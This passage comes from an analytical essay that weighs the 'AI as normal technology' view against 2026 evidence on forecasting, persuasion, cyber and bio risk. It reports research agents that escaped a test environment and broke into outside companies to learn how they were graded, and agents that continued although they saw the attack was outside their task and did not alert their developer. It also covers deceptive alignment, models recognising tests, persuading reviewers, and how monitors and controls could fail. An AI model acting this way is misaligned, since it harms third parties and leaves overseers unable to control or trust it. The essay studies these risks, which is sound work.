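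Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The objection is directly relevant because the prediction was mainly about teams, and Good Judgment's own research found that teams consistently beat individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute also describes its result as parity rather than outperformance, and warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

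Good Judgment also suggests that AI systems may mostly copy market prices. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was given. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the prices supplied with the questions. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If the calculation is right, the tie is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it seems. The calculation would also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that little accuracy is left to gain.

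In the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, hundreds of entrants, both human and AI, made forecasts over the same period. They predicted the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, among other things. Entrants scored highest if their forecasts stayed closest to the true answer for longest. AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and it was the first time one had won. A year earlier, a bot built on Google's Gemini had come 37th of 551. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

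The Cup is weaker evidence than its result suggests. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, the questions covered only about four months, and many had little to do with geopolitics. Telling the Future had already described recent tournament successes as more like exhibition results than wins in strict head-to-head contests.

The evidence so far does not settle the forecasting prediction. AI has matched superforecasters who worked mostly alone and beaten a mixed field, but neither result shows that it can beat a trained team at forecasting geopolitics. If AI systems level off near their present accuracy, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right that AI would not greatly outperform people. Even at equal accuracy, though, AI can be much faster and cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch takes ten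 minutes and charges a few dollars.

Conditional forecasting, or estimating how one event would change the chances of another, may be the more important skill for safety. A system trying to get around its supervisors would have to predict how they would respond to each action it might take. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the experts he consulted thought AI was still worse at such questions than top superforecasters.

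### An experiment with debaters and fundraisers

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, and less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. They measured each effect against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject.

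| Human persuaders | Background | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Representative British sample of online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

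The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after spending another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately and, after allowing for chance, found nobody better than AI.

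AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to a debater's pace and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and across the experiment the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but it appears to have been decisive in persuasion by text.

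### Whether giving to charity is against one's interest

People give up nothing when they change their minds about a policy in a survey, so these results don't test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. The fourth experiment came closer to testing it. Participants talked to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

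Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted this kind of test a year earlier. Discussing a study in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, they noted that people often donate voluntarily. They are right that such donations prove little, because someone who gives a few pence to a children's charity has probably done something they approve of, even though it leaves them slightly poorer.

The distinction is harder to apply to dangerous cases, though. People who fall for investment fraud rarely think they are acting against their own interest, because the fraudster has convinced them the investment is good. A better test would measure whether people notice when somebody is misleading them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Higher stakes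 might make people more careful, but researchers can't ethically test this by putting participants' savings at risk.

The prediction about self-interest is therefore also undecided. But the reasoning behind it, that people are close to the limit at persuasion, has turned out to be wrong for text conversations between strangers. It might still hold face to face, or when the listener trusts the human persuader.

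### What the results mean for control

The persuasion result matters more for control than the forecasting results, because much oversight consists of people reading what an AI system has written. A system seeking approval for bad work could give its reviewer dozens of plausible claims, more than anyone has time to check. AI's effect on attitudes faded in the experiment from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but even a temporary effect could do harm when one approval is enough to release money or software.

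The survey participants, however, had little reason to be suspicious and little to lose, whereas a trained reviewer supervising an AI system can expect deception, check claims with other tools and ask a colleague. The experiment also suggests that limiting how much and how fast a system may write to its reviewer would be an easy precaution. Spending limits and automatic shut-offs are safer still, because they don't depend on anyone's judgement at the time.

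Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control is tractable has therefore lost some of its support, though these results don't refute it. They said control would be easier especially if concerns about superhuman persuasion were unfounded, and it is no longer reasonable to call them unfounded. They also chose persuasion as an area where they expected AI not to greatly outperform people, so these results should lower confidence in similar predictions about abilities that nobody has tested yet. Safety researchers could test the claim about control more directly by paying trained reviewers to reject flawed work and measuring how often an AI system persuades them to approve it.

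## The agent incidents of 2026 and whether oversight can do without alignment

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* claims that controlling AI without aligning it is not particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor base their optimism about safety on this broader claim, and never relied much on having a person approve an AI system's work. Alignment changes the model itself, usually through further training, whereas control puts external limits on what it can do. If control is enough, people can use very capable AI safely even though alignment is, as both sides agree, still unsolved.

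In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The attack is the most important evidence so far about whether control is enough, because OpenAI had more money and expertise to devote to control than almost any other organisation that uses AI.

### How control could work without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's first reason for confidence is that organisations adopt technology in stages. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that power would help, so it takes control of the world's resources, including those people need to survive, and turns them into paperclips.

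Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They argue that no organisation would let such a robot make important decisions, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably.

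This is a good argument about faults that appear at random. If a system misbehaves in one of every 100 tasks, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in 500 small tasks is more than 99 percent, so its owners will almost certainly discover the fault before they trust it with anything larger. But the calculation only holds if the system behaves the same way in small tasks as in large ones. It doesn't apply to a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do harm, a possibility known as deceptive alignment.

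People who hold the superintelligence view regard deceptive alignment as a time bomb, because a superintelligent system could defeat any attempt to find out whether it was really aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine the inside of a model, and that advances in AI improve the detection of deception as well as deception itself. The engineering is far from finished, since the value of looking inside, they add, depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

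Their remaining argument relies on layered defences. Financial controls, safety regulations and well-protected infrastructure can stop a harmful action whether it comes from a criminal, a mistake or a misaligned AI system. These defences work without anyone knowing what the system is trying to do, which is an advantage when nobody can reliably find out.

### Spies and spam filters

Scott Alexander and his colleagues agree that any safety plan should include control. In their scenario, *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. They also grant, in the AI Futures Project response, that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or more inclined to act on its own. They think it will become both, so they see control mainly as a way to gain time.

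To explain what would change, they borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everybody else. A good password and some caution with emails will protect most people from the second group, but nothing an ordinary person does will stop Mossad.

Organisations that have to worry about such opponents add espionage methods to their computer security, and one of the most important is checking that their own agents are loyal. The CIA still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is. Alexander and his colleagues think that a safety plan without alignment leaves out this check.

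Ordinary cybersecurity can do without alignment, they argue, because it relies on assumptions that a hostile superintelligence would violate. Defenders can trust some of their tools, such as Gmail's spam filter, not to work against them. Most attackers have fewer resources than a state. Even a hacker who escapes arrest can't overthrow the legal system that protects everyone else.

The assumption about friends could fail much sooner than the others. An AI agent works inside a company's systems with permissions the company gave it, so it is closer to an employee than an outside hacker. It could misuse those permissions without being superintelligent.

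But the comparison with espionage also supports control. Intelligence agencies vet their staff, but they also restrict what each officer can see, because vetting sometimes fails. AI developers can test a model in ways that no agency can test a suspected spy, such as running the same model through thousands of invented situations. But they also face a danger that agencies don't, because a company may run a thousand copies of a misaligned model at the same time.

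Some researchers would reject the phrase "control without alignment" because they count sufficient alignment of goals among the conditions for being in control (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026, *Reframing AI loss of control*). This dispute is partly about words, since Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" for restraints outside the model. The substantive disagreement is about how well those restraints hold when an AI system is working against them.

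### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, said in mid-July 2026 that it had detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that OpenAI said on 21 July that two of its most capable models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing the models' abilities in what it believed was a controlled environment. Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) reported that an agent got out, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure to meet the goal of the test. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reported that the intrusion also reached a customer's account at another company, Modal Labs, but not Modal's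 core platform.

The activity at first looked like the work of a single agent, but it involved hundreds. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the agents' goal was to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In a later account, OpenAI traced the activity to one of several research models that it had begun training in May and June and did not intend to release publicly.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

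In September, another OpenAI research model briefly gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had barred its most advanced models from accessing the internet during training and improved its systems for monitoring them and shutting them down.

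OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Negligence or disloyalty

Many security experts think the word "rogue" misdescribes what happened at Hugging Face. "Was this really running amok? No," Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American. The security company Bitdefender blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its testing system. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it makes the company's products seem powerful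 and draws attention away from its responsibility.

Khlaaf is right that OpenAI is responsible, and Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. But the company's negligence doesn't show that the agents' behaviour was unimportant. If a clerk steals from a vault that the bank left open, the bank has been careless and also employs a dishonest clerk.

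The agents' messages suggest that the second problem was real. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most of them continued. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of roughly 1,200 agents, investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did.

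These messages don't prove that the agents had intentions like a person's, and Khlaaf denies that they had any. Alexander's comparison doesn't depend on whether they did. An agency that hires an officer wants to know whether he will use his access for its purposes and report colleagues who don't, and OpenAI's agents failed that test by their actions.

The messages also contain a little evidence, from a single agent, that alignment can help after control has failed. Once the barriers around the test had failed, this agent stopped short of deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure, citing "huge ethical risks", although it kept using the access it had gained. If that was its real reason, its training acted as another layer of defence and prevented some of the damage.

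Narayanan and Kapoor published their interpretation in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with the security experts that OpenAI neglected its defences, and say that known control methods would have prevented the attack. They are probably right, and this is the best evidence from the affair for their claim about control, because it means OpenAI could have stopped very capable agents with methods it already had, without any advance in alignment.

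However, a model that stopped and told somebody when it noticed it was outside its task would also have prevented the attack. The company had neither safeguard, and either would have been enough, so the accident can't show which one people can do without.

Defences that are adequate against a single attacker may also be inadequate against a large group of agents. As an invented example, suppose a company has three layers of defence that fail independently, and each stops 90 percent of attempts. Only one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three, but with 1,200 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent. Real agents can do better than that if they share what they learn, because one success then helps the rest get through. Alignment would help because it reduces the number of attempts.

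In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) imagines engineers removing the seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes from cars before crash-testing them, and the public concluding from the results that cars are inherently unsafe. He thinks most of the worrying incidents are like these tests, because the models were running without their usual protections.

Hanania has a point about how to interpret test results. A model that behaves badly without safeguards may behave much better with them, and developers need to know what it can do in both conditions. But a crash test takes place in a closed hall and destroys only the developer's own property, whereas in July the model got out of its test environment and affected someone else's systems. The incident is weak evidence about how dangerous the finished product will be, but strong evidence about how carefully the company was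 running its tests.

### Early warnings and late discoveries

The events after the attack fit the normal-technology view fairly well. People found the intrusion, traced it to its source and published much of what they learned. Narayanan and Kapoor say this supports what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was fairly small, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit the safety community with keeping up pressure on the companies. If dangerous behaviour always appears first in a mild form, society can correct it before it becomes catastrophic.

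GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of staged adoption working as "AI as Normal Technology" describes. Like the paper's robot that steals paperclips, the model overstepped its instructions in early trials. OpenAI responded by giving up a planned release, even though it was competing hard for customers.

The discovery of the July attack is less reassuring, because the victim, Hugging Face, announced it before OpenAI said its own models were responsible. That is good evidence for putting defences outside the AI system. Bitdefender, which sells security software and so has an interest in the subject, reports that Hugging Face's own AI-powered tools spotted the unusual activity. But Hugging Face is a technology company specialising in AI, and a hospital or town council might not have noticed anything.

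The known incidents are also weak evidence that dangerous behaviour will always be visible, because people can only count the incidents that somebody has found, and clumsy agents are the easiest to catch. The warnings to more than 100 organisations came from a review that began after the Hugging Face attack, so some of those organisations may not have known that anything had happened. If agents become better at hiding their activity as they become more capable, early warnings will become rarer as the danger grows, and the continuity hypothesis will have held only while agents were less dangerous.

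### Harm before deployment

A more serious difficulty for the normal-technology view is that the model behind the Hugging Face attack was still in training. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected risks to arise mainly in deployment.

Staged adoption gives no protection at that point, because testing is how a developer finds out what a system will do. The argument depends on the first trials being harmless. Owners can safely watch a robot fetch paperclips if the worst it can do is run a red light or steal from a shop. If a trial can itself damage other companies, the developer needs strong controls before it has learned how the system behaves, and has to choose them without knowing exactly what they must withstand.

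Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this in their September essay. They write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

The concession about precautions is the most damaging to the original argument. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth running. That reasoning applies to a product that customers can reject, but much less to a research model, which has no customers and whose developer may learn more by giving it more freedom. Unless laws or voluntary agreements make up for this, a company will have weaker incentives to control its most experimental systems than its finished ones.

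The attack also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific prediction about agents built with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to maximise a single measure of success over a long period. They predicted that in open-ended real-world situations, such agents would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". They knew that this kind of training can go wrong, and gave the example of a program in a boat-racing game that learned to circle one area and hit the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

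Like the boat, the agents in July pursued a good result on a test in a way its designers did not want, but they broke into a company instead of going round in circles. It isn't clear how closely their training matched the kind Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, so the incident is not a clean test of the prediction. It does show that an agent can miss the purpose of its task and still be capable enough to do harm.

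Staged adoption has another weakness that more careful testing might not fix, which is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In the earlier example, a fault that appeared in one task out of 100 was almost certain to show up over 500 trials. But if the model recognises every trial and avoids the fault, even 5,000 trials won't reveal it. Organisations would then promote the system to important work based on a record that doesn't predict how it will behave there.

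The July agents show that recognising a test doesn't always lead to good behaviour. They were trying to learn how they were being graded, so they had evidently treated the exercise as a test, and they attacked another company anyway. A system that recognises a test can mislead the designers by behaving well, or it can direct its efforts at the test itself. Designers need different precautions for these two problems, such as making tests closely resemble ordinary work to address the first and using much stronger isolation to address the second.

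### How much control can do

By September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had become less confident about control. In the AI as Normal Technology essay, they call it "not a solved problem" and say that people will be able to control increasingly capable agents only if they invest enough in control. They want research into better methods, work to turn existing methods into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with agents' capabilities.

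This doesn't strictly contradict what they wrote in 2025, because a problem can need extensive research without needing a breakthrough. But it is difficult to reconcile with the remark that control doesn't seem particularly hard. The change also strengthens the view's own case for funding research on control.

OpenAI's work during the pause gives some idea of how difficult the task is. The company set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and they found several, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. That assurance is useful but modest, since it leaves open whether an agent could escape with more effort. According to NDTV, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they too had found several new vulnerabilities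 in OpenAI's internal systems.

These searches arguably support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AI helps defenders. OpenAI used agents to find the holes before other agents did, and it could repeat the search with every new model. But an escaping agent needs only one serious hole that the defenders missed, so they have to find nearly all of them. Each generation of models may also find weaknesses that the last one could not, so the known methods that would have been enough in July may not be enough for the models of 2028.

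Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that additional spending on control will probably do more good than additional spending on alignment. They say alignment has received most of the attention and investment, even though the AI community accepts in principle that it needs several kinds of defence. For now they are probably right, because when a company has neglected basic precautions, adopting them is cheap and does a lot of good. Once those precautions are in place, further improvements will cost more, and additional spending on alignment could then do more good. Their argument therefore supports putting additional money into control for now, but it doesn't show that people can stop working on alignment.

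Control may even depend partly on alignment. No human team can read everything that a thousand agents write, so much of the monitoring has to be automatic. The AI monitors that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend will provide protection only if they do what their owners intend. A monitor that is no more likely to report wrongdoing than the agents in July were would not help.

Making a monitor trustworthy is easier than aligning a very capable agent. A monitor can have a narrow task and no access to the internet, and its developers can test it on thousands of known cases. But a simple monitor may not understand what a much more capable agent is doing, and a monitor capable enough to understand it may need nearly as much alignment as the agent. The case for control without alignment depends on whether developers can build a monitor that understands the agent but is still much easier to make trustworthy,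 and on whether this gets harder as agents improve.

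## Cyberattacks and biological weapons, where attackers need not wait for adoption

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The problem is different when a criminal or a hostile government directs an AI system, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants is what the attacker needs. Least privilege doesn't help much either, since attackers set the system's permissions on their own computers.

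Derek Thompson debated this kind of danger in May 2026 with Kapoor and Narayanan, who proposed the normal-technology view. Thompson called their original essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI, but he accepted only its economic argument. According to their reply, published by the Knight Institute, he argues that AI acquires abilities its developers did not foresee and could quickly become dangerous in many new fields. He thinks this compels governments to adopt "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

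Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, since a criminal gang needs only a model and a target. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on the offence-defence balance and resilience rather than on slow diffusion.

### Slow adoption on the defenders' side

The concession implies, though Kapoor and Narayanan don't spell it out, that attackers can start using AI sooner than most defenders. Most defenders are organisations, so they still have to go through the slow adoption process that attackers skip. The decades of delay that protect society from sudden unemployment therefore also delay its defences against these attacks.

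Suppose defenders get a new AI capability first and attackers get an equivalent one *L* months later. An organisation that needs *R* months to find and repair its weaknesses with the new capability is exposed for *R* − *L* months, or not at all if *R* is smaller than *L*. If *L* is six months, a software company that needs two months is not exposed, but a hospital that needs 36 months is exposed for 30.

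Nonproliferation is meant to lengthen *L* by keeping powerful models away from attackers, and resilience is meant to shorten *R*. The model leaves out, among other things, an organisation's other defences and the chance that nobody attacks it. But it explains why the same capability can be harmless to one organisation and dangerous to another, and why a single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders would be misleading.

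### Simulated attacks on company networks

The best public evidence about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

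AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the systems that run industrial machinery.

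These networks were easy targets. The model started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and the tests didn't penalize it for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A harder test followed within eight months. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger protections and no planted attack route, with help from a security company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run.

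| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
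| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a small gang could afford to attack many targets, and a school could afford to test its own network, though it would still need someone to fix the flaws.

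The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' standard protections. The network had automatic security software but no staff watching for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of defenders in the test is therefore little reassurance for a hospital with old equipment and no IT staff at night.

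OpenAI had already announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

Sceptics reply that similar warnings have come to little. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions their argument that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and no catastrophe followed. This is some evidence that capability in tests does not immediately lead to damage. It is weaker evidence about what happens when attackers can run an equally capable model privately, because OpenAI can monitor GPT-5.5's users and ban them. Smaller attacks have also occurred. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'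 UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

### How long the lead lasts

The length of *L* depends largely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models with earlier closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. The better of the two, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released about seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

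Other measurements show a similar gap. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models. In July 2026, a joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

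If the lag of four to seven months holds, open models will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* also reports an expectation that open models may gain comparable abilities in 2027. But AISI warns that its comparison can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onwards. The lag could also fall below four months if someone stole a closed model.

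### The precedent of automated bug-finding

Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about cyberattacks mainly because software defenders have faced something similar before. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would make a program run each part of its code. Both kinds of tool find flaws on a scale no person could match, and both have been freely available for years.

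Attackers could use these tools as easily as defenders, but they came to be used mainly for defence. Defenders had deeper access to the software they were testing, and the security industry paid for much of the tools' development. When a defender finds and repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools. Kapoor and Narayanan infer that society has already absorbed one change from human to superhuman bug-finding without extraordinary measures, and ask why the next one should need them.

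They write that during the earlier change, the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset" for a short period, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think governments might have reduced the damage by acting sooner.

The precedent is good evidence that a powerful tool does not necessarily favour attackers just because they can get it. But a fuzzer only detects that a program crashed. A skilled person still has to work out whether the crash is useful, turn it into an attack, and get from the first compromised computer to the valuable ones. The shortage of people who can do this has limited the number of serious attacks. In Zero Energy, the models did all of that work, so AI may remove this limit.

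Finding a software flaw also doesn't protect a system until someone installs the fix. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* names WannaCry among the most damaging attacks of the past decade that exploited software flaws. It disrupted British hospitals in 2017, two months after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used, so better bug-finding by Microsoft would not have protected them.

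Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be "at real risk", and that AI companies' programmes to help defenders are important but insufficient. They want experts to use AI to probe these organisations for weaknesses, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products.

Haigh wants British organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, monitor their systems continuously and disconnect old equipment they can't patch. He says none of this is new, and that the tools to protect Britain from AI-powered attacks already exist. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that resilience can work, but it also shows that knowing what to do has not been enough to make many organisations do it.

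### What safeguards inside a model can stop

If vulnerable organisations can't protect themselves in time, developers could train models to refuse to help attack them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay that such refusals will never be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful depends on context the model doesn't have. An attacker can ask for a summary of someone's public profile, then for a persuasive email, then for help with a login script. Each request is harmless on its own, and the attacker combines the results only in their own software.

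A developer could give the model more context for judging a user's intent, such as the user's search history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would collect sensitive data in one place and violate the principle of least privilege. Stricter refusals would also hurt defenders, who need help finding flaws in important software, while determined attackers could train their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor still think refusals are worth having because they make casual misuse harder.

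Recent tests of open models support their pessimism. AISI found that the safeguards on the open models it tested hardly impeded its evaluations, and it notes that anyone with a model's parameters can often remove its training to refuse. Kimi K3 helped develop attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Their argument is weaker against the safeguards around a closed model. The company that runs the model sees all of a customer's requests, so it can notice a pattern that no single request reveals. It can also check who the customer is and close the account. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can spread the work over several accounts or companies, and a security tester hired to break into a network makes the same requests as a thief. OpenAI's policy for Astra partly addresses this by giving the most dangerous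 abilities only to users OpenAI has selected.

### Biological weapons

Software defenders can distribute a repair to millions of computers in a day. The response to a biological attack is slower, because infected people may pass on a dangerous pathogen before anyone has identified it, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Most protection against such an attack therefore has to be in place beforehand.

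*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. The risk requires only that AI reduce the skill a person needs to make a weapon, not that an AI system have its own goals or escape anyone's control. Someone could therefore reject the superintelligence view completely and still worry about such a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that biological weapons are a real danger, but they deny that the danger is specific to AI. Information about such weapons is already widely available online. They point out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and rarely write down. They would defend at those later steps by screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly, tracking who obtains dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look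 for gaps. These measures would work equally well against attackers who don't use AI.

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI adds much to what the internet already offers in a randomised trial of 153 novices, who attempted a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 percent of the people with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages correspond to four people with AI and five without.

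Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around this estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

The trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position as it stood in 2025. Written instructions were not enough for most novices, with or without AI, so practical skill seemed to be a barrier. The trial also counts against the LessWrong post's claim that AI models already give meaningful help, at least for beginners using the models of that time.

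But the trial can't rule out an effect that would matter for security. So few people finished the core sequence that even a large benefit could have gone undetected. Small benefits can also multiply. Suppose a project requires success in three independent tasks. If AI makes each task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the project becomes about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. If the effect on each task were instead at the lower end of the interval, the project would become less than half as likely to succeed.

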